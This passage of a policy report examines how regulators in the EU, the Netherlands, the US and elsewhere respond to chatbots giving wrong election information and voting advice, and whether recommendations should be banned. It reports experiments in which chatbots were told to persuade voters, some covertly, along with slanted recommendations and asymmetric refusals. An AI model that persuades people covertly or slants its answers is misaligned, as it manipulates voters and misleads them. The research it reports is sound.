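Because ChatGPT searched the web, its answer falls within the designation even on the narrow reading. If it had answered without searching, OpenAI could dispute that the designation applied. Either way, one wrong answer doesn't breach the DSA. The Commission would need to show that OpenAI had failed to assess or reduce a risk. The procedures for removing illegal posts don't apply, because the wrong date isn't illegal content.

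The quickest remedy is for OpenAI to correct the answer itself, which doesn't depend on the Commission. Clara could report the answer to OpenAI, but she has no reason to doubt it. A journalist or the electoral authority is more likely to notice the error and contact the company. The guidelines recommend that companies prepare for such incidents with a tested procedure that involves senior managers. If OpenAI had one, it could probably correct the date within hours by adding an instruction or giving the official page priority in ChatGPT's searches.

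If OpenAI did nothing, the authority could go to its national coordinator, which could ask the Commission to act. The Commission could then ask OpenAI how many people had received the wrong date, whether it had tested ChatGPT in that language and whether it had used official data. Under the DSA's recitals, companies should consider how many people a harm could affect and whether it is reversible. If 200,000 people asked for the date and 2% got the wrong one, 4,000 voters might miss the election and would be unable to vote later.

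The case would depend largely on how OpenAI had prepared. If it had identified outdated election dates as a risk, tested for them, connected ChatGPT to the electoral authority's data and reacted quickly, the Commission would probably find no breach, even though some voters had received the wrong date. But OpenAI could be in breach if it had never tested ChatGPT's answers about elections, even if ChatGPT had given Clara the right date.

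None of this would be finished by 6 June. In the Bing case, 74 days passed between the Commission's first questions and the deadline for Microsoft's second reply. In an emergency, the Commission can order temporary measures, but only once it has enough evidence to suggest a breach. A full case takes much longer. The Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, almost 19 months after opening proceedings. At that pace, a case opened just after Clara's election would end in January 2029.

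## What have authorities elsewhere done?

Outside Brazil, national and state authorities have mostly warned voters about chatbots and asked companies to improve them. In the fullest examples, the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice before the 2025 general election, and five US state election chiefs complained to Elon Musk about Grok in 2024. None of these officials ordered a company to change an answer.

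### The Dutch search for legal powers

In February 2026, a month before Dutch municipal elections, news outlets reported that AI voting aids were misleading people in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen. One site recommended parties that weren't standing. Another, keus.nl, was a small tool made for the election rather than a general-purpose chatbot, but it ran on the same kind of model, Claude.

Bikker, a Dutch member of parliament, asked the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, who could stop AI voting aids. Heerma replied that no Dutch body had the power to act against one for being unreliable, opaque or hard to understand, and that national law gave the government too little basis to regulate chatbots used for the same purpose (Bikker and Heerma, *Vragen van het lid Bikker*, 2026). The maker of one such voting aid, keus.nl, took it offline voluntarily.

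Heerma was also cautious on principle. Dutch governments had always stayed out of voting aids because the state should be neutral in an election, and a minister who corrects a tool's account of the parties is correcting how his own rivals are described. He promised to study whether the government could and should help keep such tools reliable. In July, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2026) was still studying this with help from the data protection authority and had not proposed a rule.

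The Authority for Consumers and Markets, which coordinates enforcement of the DSA in the Netherlands, came closest to a formal inquiry. In December 2025, it asked the designated platforms and search engines for their internal reviews of the October election and told them to publish a version. Heerma (2026) informed parliament in *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* that all of them had replied, though some hadn't finished their reviews. The European Commission only recommends these reviews, so a company could have declined. The request didn't cover ChatGPT, which was designated almost nine months later. The regulator could send OpenAI the same request after the Dutch provincial elections of March 2027.

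### How the data protection authority tested chatbots

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a warning about chatbots on 21 October 2025, eight days before the general election. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, which is made by the French company Mistral.

To grade the chatbots' advice, the authority built voter profiles, each a set of opinions that fitted a particular party. It based them on policy statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two well-known Dutch voting advice applications that compare a user's answers with the parties' positions. It made 200 profiles for every party in parliament, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). It then gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked for the three most suitable parties and compared the advice with the party each profile was built to fit.

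Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that in more than 56% of cases, the four chatbots put first either the PVV (Geert Wilders's far-right party) or GroenLinks-PvdA (an alliance of the Greens and Labour). For one chatbot, the share was above 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the overall shares as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

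Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compared the 56% with opinion polls, which had the two parties on 20% and 16%. That comparison understates how much the chatbots favoured them, because the authority created the same number of profiles for each party instead of a cross-section of voters. If it included all 15 parties then in parliament, only 13% of the profiles belonged to the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. Even if the chatbots matched all of those correctly, 43% of their first choices would have sent another party's profile to one of these two.

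Some of those answers were probably near misses, since a profile for D66, a progressive liberal party, may suit GroenLinks-PvdA almost as well. But near misses can't explain why the chatbots almost never put the farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the SGP or DENK first, even when a profile matched the party's views exactly.

The authority calls the pattern a vacuum-cleaner effect, in which one party on the left and one on the right get most of the profiles on their side and hardly any go to the centre. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick the party that seems a safe choice for a left-wing or right-wing voter and fail to distinguish between parties with similar programmes. Fame alone doesn't explain the results, since the chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with much less media coverage, surprisingly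 often.

The test is strong evidence about how four chatbots responded to a list of opinions in the autumn of 2025. The companies have replaced their models since then, and few voters type out such a list. Someone who writes two sentences about rent and immigration gives a chatbot less information, so its advice might be worse, though it could also ask a follow-up question, which the test did not cover.

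### What the authority told voters and companies

The Dutch authority told people not to use chatbots for voting advice, because nobody can check how they arrive at it, and called on companies to stop their chatbots from giving it. It accepted that chatbots can make election information more accessible. Van der Burgt pointed out that chatbots already decline to help with improvised weapons, and wanted the same mechanism used for voting advice. The authority could only ask companies to do this, but Brazil's court made something similar compulsory five months later.

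The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wasn't satisfied with how companies responded to its earlier warning about chatbots giving voting advice. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), published in February, says the measures companies had announced to prevent such advice often didn't work. The authority repeated its warning for the municipal elections in March.

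Chatbots are likely to do worse on questions about local elections than on questions about national ones. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth* describes a second test by the authority, in which fewer than 1% of recommendations from five chatbots named a local party. That figure may be unreliable, because Beeble sells encrypted e-mail and its blog post is a second-hand account. A local weakness is still plausible, since ITS Rio also found more errors in answers about Brazil's governors than about its president.

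### How voting advice applications differ

StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask each user about 30 questions and compare the answers with positions that the tools' makers have drawn from the parties' programmes. According to the data protection authority, these tools don't give voting advice and only show which parties fit the user's preferences. This distinction is rather weak, because a list of parties in order of agreement is a ranking, and many people will take the party at the top as a suggestion.

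A more important difference is that outsiders can check StemWijzer's results. If it wrongly recorded that the CDA opposed a tax, the party could point to the entry, and one correction would fix the result for every later user. ChatGPT has no such entry for OpenAI to correct.

Because the Dutch authority built its test profiles from the applications' own statements, it counted a disagreement between a chatbot and the applications as the chatbot's mistake, even though an application can misjudge a party too. But such misjudgments could hardly explain why the chatbots' answers clustered around the same two parties.

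Voting advice applications also have a weakness that chatbots can help with. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that someone who doesn't understand ten of the 38 statements in Wahl-O-Mat, the German equivalent, ends up clicking at random, and the tool turns those clicks into a match. A chatbot can explain the terms first. In Zhu's study, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed, though they may not have been better informed.

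Some researchers have built their own chatbots for voters. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop one that explains difficult words in Dutch voting statements, using answers that researchers wrote in advance. Michel Schimpf and his colleagues launched Wahl.Chat before Germany's 2025 election. Unlike Kamoen's chatbot, it uses generative AI, but it relies on party manifestos and tells users when a party has no position on a subject. Schimpf admits that a determined user can still push it towards a biased answer.

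### Why a data regulator acted

Since January 2023, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI among Dutch regulators. Its *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* (2025) describes part of this job as mapping risks that cut across the regulators' fields, with particular attention to transparency and arbitrary results. Chatbots' voting advice raised both concerns. The test had little to do with privacy, and the warning didn't accuse any company of breaking data protection law.

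The Dutch Electoral Council has a different job, which is to instruct and support the municipalities that run elections. A new law expanded that role in time for the March vote. To test voting advice, the council would have had to judge which party best fits which opinions, which would be awkward for a body that all parties must trust to be neutral. It did use its newsletter to ask municipalities to warn residents about AI voting aids. The association of Dutch municipalities also strongly advised against using them.

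### The American letter about Grok

Within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024, Grok said that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. It had not passed in any of them. These were deadlines for changing the presidential candidates on the ballot, not for registering to vote. A reader could have concluded that the Democrats were too late to replace Biden, but wouldn't have missed the chance to vote because of the error.

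Only paying subscribers of X could use Grok at the time, and X asked them in a disclaimer to verify the chatbot's answers. People nevertheless copied the wrong answer into posts on several social networks, where it reached millions. Grok kept repeating it until X corrected the error on 31 July, ten days later.

On 5 August, the chief election officials of Minnesota, Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk, asking X to have Grok send Americans with election questions to CanIVote.org (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). They cited OpenAI as an example because ChatGPT was already doing this. They also reminded Musk of his own promise to make the platform the most accurate source of information in the world. Their letter doesn't mention any law that X might have broken.

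Within three weeks, X changed Grok to show a link to Vote.gov, the federal government's voting site, before its answers about elections (Fernando, 2024, *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*). The officials thanked X, although they had asked it to link to a different site.

X had corrected the false deadlines five days before the officials sent the letter, so the only change the letter can have caused is the link. The link helps people who follow it, but Grok could still give a wrong deadline below it.

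Dutch officials have preferred to meet with companies. By March 2026, Heerma's ministry had talked to Anthropic and OpenAI about reliable election information and agreed to stay in contact, but Heerma reported no specific promises from either. Google had made a firmer commitment, confirming in February that its search engine would continue to refer people to the government's election site, elkestemtelt.nl. But a link in Google Search doesn't add the site's information to answers from Gemini or ChatGPT.

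### The United States after the 2026 midterms

American officials mostly gave voters advice before the midterms. ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (July 2026) described election officials as cautious about chatbots, although some saw an opportunity in them. In October, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, warned people not to rely on chatbots for election information because they can get polling places, deadlines and voting requirements wrong (*New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing*, 2026). The day before the vote, McQue reported that chatbots were still making such errors and recommending candidates.

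James could have taken stronger action than a warning, because her office can sue companies for deceiving consumers. But a lawsuit would have taken far longer than the three weeks left before the election, and she would have had to show that a company misled its customers even though its product carried a notice telling them to check the answers.

Many states have laws against deceptive deepfakes of candidates. These laws don't apply when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, because the answer doesn't imitate anyone. It is unclear whether any state has a law specifically about chatbots' answers to voters.

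Neither of the two US federal election bodies can set standards for chatbots' answers to voters. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI and said its existing ban on fraudulently posing as a candidate or party applies whatever technology someone uses. That ban doesn't cover a chatbot that answers in its own name. The Election Assistance Commission helps state and local officials run elections, but Congress gave it almost no power to make rules.

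The First Amendment would constrain a state that wanted to go further, because it protects a good deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected. But in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), it said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

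The word "intended" is a serious obstacle in a chatbot case. OpenAI doesn't want ChatGPT to give an outdated deadline, so a law against deliberate deception would rarely cover such an error. A state could instead punish every wrong answer, or only those that a careful company would have prevented, but such a law would be easier to challenge.

Brazil's ban would be even harder to copy in the United States. Americans have a constitutional right to endorse candidates, newspapers do it regularly, and a company would argue that its chatbot's answers deserve the same protection. The company might lose, because courts haven't settled how far a chatbot's output counts as anyone's speech. It would have a weaker case against a law that only required chatbots to link to an official site when someone asks how to vote, though it could still object that the state was forcing it to speak.

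### Election bodies that have concentrated on fabricated content

In India and South Korea, officials' public statements on AI in 2026 were mainly about material that people create to deceive others. The Election Commission of India held a conference for more than 260 media and communication officers in July. Commissioner Vivek Joshi warned them that deepfakes and synthetic content could erode trust in institutions, according to ANI's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026). The article mentions no measures governing what chatbots tell voters.

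South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, called ministers together on 14 April, 50 days before local elections. The Ministry of Justice's *정부, 투명하고 공정한 선거관리 총력 지원* (2026) explains that the meeting took place more than a month earlier than usual because of the threat from fake news made with AI. The government promised strict punishment. That can work against someone who fakes a recording of a candidate, but it is less suited to a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date by mistake, because no one intended to deceive the voter.

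Germany offers voters a better tool instead of a rule on chatbots. The government-approved Wahl-O-Mat helps people choose how to vote, and many Germans use it, but it does nothing for those who ask a chatbot anyway. It is unclear whether Britain, Canada, Australia or Mexico has imposed any specific duty on companies for the answers their chatbots give voters.

### Why most authorities stop at advice

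Many authorities lack the legal power to do more, and the powers they have suit other problems. The Dutch interior ministry, for example, can alert X, Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat to posts that threaten the conduct of an election, and the companies have agreed to give its reports priority. The companies apply their own terms of use to the posts, since the ministry can't order them to remove anything. The arrangement doesn't include OpenAI, and the ministry sent only two reports during the 2025 general election, one to X and one to Meta.

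The ministry limits these reports to the election process, excludes subjects such as campaign promises, and publishes the reports afterwards. An electoral authority with the same limit couldn't object to a chatbot's summary of the government's record, even if the summary was poor.

Testing chatbots also takes staff that few election offices have, whereas a municipal office can pass on a warning from a newsletter in an afternoon. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has a directorate for algorithms, which could build thousands of profiles and analyse the results. But even specialist regulators are short of resources. In its February report, the authority complained that many EU countries, including the Netherlands, were well behind in setting up supervision of the AI Act, partly because they hadn't arranged the funding.

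Finally, the companies are usually based in another country. Heerma gave this as his reason for taking the problem to the European Commission.

A Dutch case against Meta shows one way around a regulator's lack of jurisdiction. In 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in a Dutch court over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The two Dutch regulators that enforce the DSA had no jurisdiction over Meta because its European base is in Ireland, but the court did. The judge ordered Meta to make a feed without profiling easier to find and keep, with penalties of up to €5 million if it didn't comply.

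That route would be harder to use against a chatbot. Bits of Freedom relied on a specific right that the DSA gives users of very large platforms. The DSA doesn't give voters a similar right to a correct polling date.

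## Is there a good case for banning voting recommendations?

There is a reasonable case for stopping general-purpose chatbots from telling people whom to vote for. The main reason is that nobody can see why a chatbot recommends a particular candidate. The case depends much less on evidence that chatbots change many votes. The case for also banning comparisons is weak.

Supporters of a ban can argue that many voters ask chatbots about elections and that the answers can change some of their votes. If the answers are slanted, neither voters nor outside researchers can see where the slant comes from. Bad advice from friends and relatives partly cancels out because it pushes people in different directions, but a slant in one model pushes all its users the same way. Because a few companies answer millions of voters, supporters can argue, such a slant could change a close result before anyone noticed.

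### How many voters ask for a recommendation?

People rarely ask chatbots for a voting recommendation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, were requests for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also uses Anthropic's data and reports that 3% of political conversations ended in advice.

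These numbers understate how many people ask. Someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for in one of 300 conversations in a year has used it for voting advice, but in only 0.3% of those conversations. Surveys of people therefore give higher numbers. Of the 5,273 US adults the Pew Research Center surveyed in mid-October, 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported, one in ten had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. Many voters ask chatbots about elections, but those who want a recommendation are a small minority.

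### Chatbots told to persuade

The best-known experiments tested chatbots that were instructed to change people's minds. In a 2025 Nature study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Their paper, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, reports larger effects on candidate preference than researchers usually find for video advertisements. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect may not carry over to a real campaign, because the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

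*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants to find what makes a chatbot persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. The same methods made the models less accurate.

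Chatbots aren't always more persuasive than older methods, though. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which talking with a persuasive chatbot was no more effective than watching a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. This is a fairer comparison than the one in *Nature*, because researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the advertisement instead of relying on the results of earlier advertising studies.

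All these experiments show what a company could do if it told its chatbot to campaign. Velez and colleagues tested what would happen if a company did this secretly. They built a chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against each participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

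That single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of secret arguments (0.034). If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21% of votes and the secret arguments 1%, which could be due to chance. There were few opportunities to make the secret arguments. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the group never came across an argument about basic income.

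Velez and colleagues' result is reassuring about companies that slip politics into unrelated conversations, but much less so about voting recommendations, because a voter who asks whom to choose has already brought up politics and wants an answer.

### Chatbots that answer ordinary questions

A chatbot can influence people without being told to persuade them, but the size of the effect varies between experiments. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered US voters and had 695 of them discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. After five exchanges, Biden's lead among the participants had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 points, and about a quarter of those who had been neutral had moved towards him.

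*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect with newer models. The researchers measured the political positions of 43 models, then had 1,523 Americans spend three minutes discussing proposals on gun control, immigration, policing or taxes with models that leaned clearly to one side on that topic. When the models simply discussed the proposal, participants were no more likely to end up on the model's side (a difference of −0.2 percentage points). When the researchers told the same models to argue for a side, the effect rose by 10.6 points. The results don't rule out an effect of perhaps a point or two when models simply discuss a proposal. The study also covered policies, and opinions about candidates may respond differently.

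People can also change their minds without all moving in the model's direction. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with one of six chatbots or, in a control group, chatted about travel. On US political issues, the participants who discussed the proposals changed their answers by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale. The average shifts tended to go the same way as in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it and questions experts. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial. The resemblance is encouraging, but unlike the chatbots, the deliberative polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together.

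A ban should be judged against what voters would do without a chatbot. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues made this comparison for the UK AI Security Institute in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), randomly assigning 1,147 people in Britain to research political issues with a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount, and the chatbot users finished slightly sooner. Agreement with progressive statements also rose equally in both groups. In a second trial, with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's views made no difference. That seems to contradict the Science study, but these participants were looking up facts, which probably gave the chatbot less chance to argue.

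Taylor and Richey report in *AI chatbots and political learning* that Americans who researched crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT also learned about as much as those who used Google.

How much a chatbot's recommendation of a candidate changes people's votes is unknown, because none of these experiments measured it. Potter and colleagues' result gives a rough idea of what a slanted chatbot might do. If one voter in ten talked to one, and the 3.9-point change in the margin lasted until polling day, the national margin would move by about 0.4 points. Lula won Brazil's 2022 runoff by 1.8 points, so a shift of that size wouldn't have changed the result. It could decide a closer election, especially a local one.

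### Can outsiders detect and explain a slant?

Researchers can detect a slant in voting advice but usually can't explain it. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) described 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election to Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to choose a party for each one. The descriptions gave each person's views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. The researchers compared Gemini's choices with a simple calculation based on experts' ratings of the parties.

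Gemini and the calculation agreed for just under 70% of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 19% under the calculation. It recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party, to under 2% instead of 5%, and hardly ever chose the BSW, another small party. Most of its mistaken recommendations were for parties on the same side of politics as the calculated match, much as in the Dutch regulator's test. If 5% of German voters had followed Gemini instead of the calculation, the AfD's national share would have been half a point higher. A shift of that size matters even more to a small party such as the BSW, which won 4.98% of the vote in 2025 and missed the 5% threshold for entering parliament.

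Atkinson and Saproza could only guess at the reasons for the ten-point tilt. The AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or Gemini may place the Christian Democrats closer to the centre on immigration than the experts do. The best argument for a ban is that an unexplained tilt of this size is troubling even if nobody intended it, and that voters who receive the advice see a plausible answer with no sign of the tilt.

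Competing chatbots may not give voters the choice of political leanings that competing newspapers give readers, so switching to a different chatbot may not help. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how the six models they tested affected people's views. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with American voters on 46 policy questions, and every model was on the Democratic side.

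However, a few widely used models are easier to test than millions of private conversations between friends. Velez and colleagues point out that secret persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could find it by asking the same questions regularly. Such audits would be better at finding slants that affect everyone than slants that depend on what a chatbot remembers about its user.

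### The right to ask for advice

A ban stops adults from getting advice they have asked for. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Brazil has ratified, protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to express opinions. Governments may restrict that freedom by law, but only where necessary for purposes such as protecting other people's rights.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter named Taylor, a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, the Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, out of the second round. She was torn between the incumbent, Karen Bass, and Nithya Raman, a city councillor, and asked Claude how to vote strategically. Claude advised her to vote for Bass. Taylor had set the goal herself, and a neighbour or a newspaper columnist could have given her the same advice.

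The best argument for treating a chatbot differently from a columnist is that a columnist gives advice in public. If a columnist had misread the polls, Raman's campaign could have said so, and other readers would have seen the correction. The campaign could not know what Claude told Taylor, or how many other voters received the same advice. A ban also leaves people free to ask anyone else. These points justify the different treatment, but they support making a chatbot's advice open to inspection at least as strongly as they support forbidding it.

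A ban would probably hurt the least informed voters most. According to Atkinson and Saproza, just over half of their sample would have chosen a party closer to their views on three issues if they had followed Gemini's advice. About 12% would have done worse. The average gain was 43% larger for people with the lowest interest in politics than for those with the highest. Established voting advice applications mostly attract young, well-educated people who already follow politics. But three issues don't cover everything that matters to a voter, and someone who chose a party for its pensions policy may have made a good choice.

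### What cautious companies would withhold

Companies that face a vague ban have an incentive to refuse too many questions, because an unlawful recommendation could bring a court order and an unnecessary refusal has few consequences for them. Voters would then lose policy comparisons as well as recommendations.

Refusals can also introduce a slant. Potter and colleagues asked 18 models about Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics. The models refused 36% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies but only 17% of those about Trump's. A voter who asked about both candidates would have heard more criticism of Trump, even though no single refusal favoured either of them.

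A chatbot can compare candidates without recommending one. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked, and ChatGPT could still discuss politics. The risk that chatbots will refuse too many questions therefore comes mainly from unclear words in a ban, such as "prioritise". A regulator could reduce that risk by publishing examples of lawful comparisons.

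A ban on recommendations wouldn't help small parties much. If a voter asks what the candidates would do about crime and the chatbot describes only the two front-runners, it has left out the other candidates without recommending anyone. A ban could even hurt small parties, because a voter who has never heard of one might discover it when a chatbot recommends it as a good match for their views. Requiring any list of candidates to be complete would help small parties more.

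Every list puts somebody first, so regulators would also have to say which orders are acceptable. Requiring alphabetical order would not stop a chatbot from writing more about one candidate than another. The models Potter and colleagues tested used an average of 170 words for the positive effects of Biden's policies and 147 for those of Trump's.

### Alternatives to a ban

Other rules would prevent different harms, and several of them could work together.

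| Rule | What it could prevent | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on recommending a candidate | Direct advice for reasons nobody can check | Slanted descriptions and omissions | Voters lose advice they asked for |
| Duty to cite official sources | Wrong deadlines and outdated lists of candidates | Bias between candidates | Authorities must keep their pages clear and current |
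| Published matching method | Matches that nobody can explain | Poor choices of questions or weights | Someone must record every candidate's positions |
| Random order | The same candidate always coming first | Differences in tone and length | Voters can't find the leading candidates as quickly |
| Ban on unrequested advice | Secret campaigning | Bias in the answers to people who ask | Regulators must define a request |
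| Warning before political answers | Some undue trust | The bias itself | Users may also reject accurate information |

Requiring chatbots to cite official sources can help correct errors about matters such as when registration closes and who is on the ballot. It doesn't address chatbots' influence on how people vote, because official sources can't settle who would be the best president. The rule would also need to require that answers report the source accurately, since a chatbot can link to the correct page and still misreport it.

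Publishing the matching method is the most direct way to address the problem of hidden reasons for a recommendation. Atkinson and Saproza's calculation is a simple example. For each issue, it multiplies the distance between the voter's position and the party's by the importance of the issue to the voter, then adds up the results. The party with the lowest total is the best match. Suppose Ana gives public spending an importance of 4 and climate policy an importance of 2. Party A agrees with her on spending but is 3 points away on climate, so its total is 6. Party B agrees with her on climate but is 2 points away on spending, so its total is 8, and Party A is the better match.

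If the designers square the distances to penalise large disagreements, Party A's total becomes 18 and Party B's 16, so Party B wins. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, in which similarly small design choices substantially changed the recommendations. Candidates can also misreport their positions to attract more matches. A published formula is therefore no more neutral than a chatbot, but parties and researchers can see the choices behind it and argue about them. A chatbot could still explain the questions, as Naomi Kamoen's chatbot does in the Netherlands, and leave the matching to a calculator with a published formula.

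To put candidates in random order, a company's software would have to shuffle the official list before passing it to the model. With ten candidates, each should come first in about 100 of 1,000 answers. An auditor could check this easily, and a count far outside the range from 80 to 120 would suggest a fault. Under this rule, Lula couldn't have come first in nearly every Brazilian answer.

Voters would lose almost nothing from a ban limited to unrequested advice. It would apply to a company that told its chatbot to promote a party in conversations about recipes or homework. But the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this kind of campaign has little effect. Participants noticed even the restrained version in the experiment, and on average they rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The ban also wouldn't address Gemini's unexplained preference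 for the AfD, because those voters would have asked for advice. In a long conversation like Adam Johnson's, it would be hard to say when a request for facts had become a request for advice.

Warnings make chatbots somewhat less persuasive. In the experiments for *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers showed some participants a short general warning before they talked to a persuasive chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about economic issues on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT changed fewer minds when the researchers had first described it as biased, even though most economists would accept its arguments.

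A sensible law could forbid general-purpose chatbots from using their own judgement to choose a candidate, but let them refer voters to a calculator with a published method if they want a match. It should expressly permit comparisons that cover every candidate under the same headings, in random order. Ana could then find out which candidates agree with her and see how the calculator worked it out. Taylor would still lose something, because a calculator based on policies could not have told her how best to stop Pratt.
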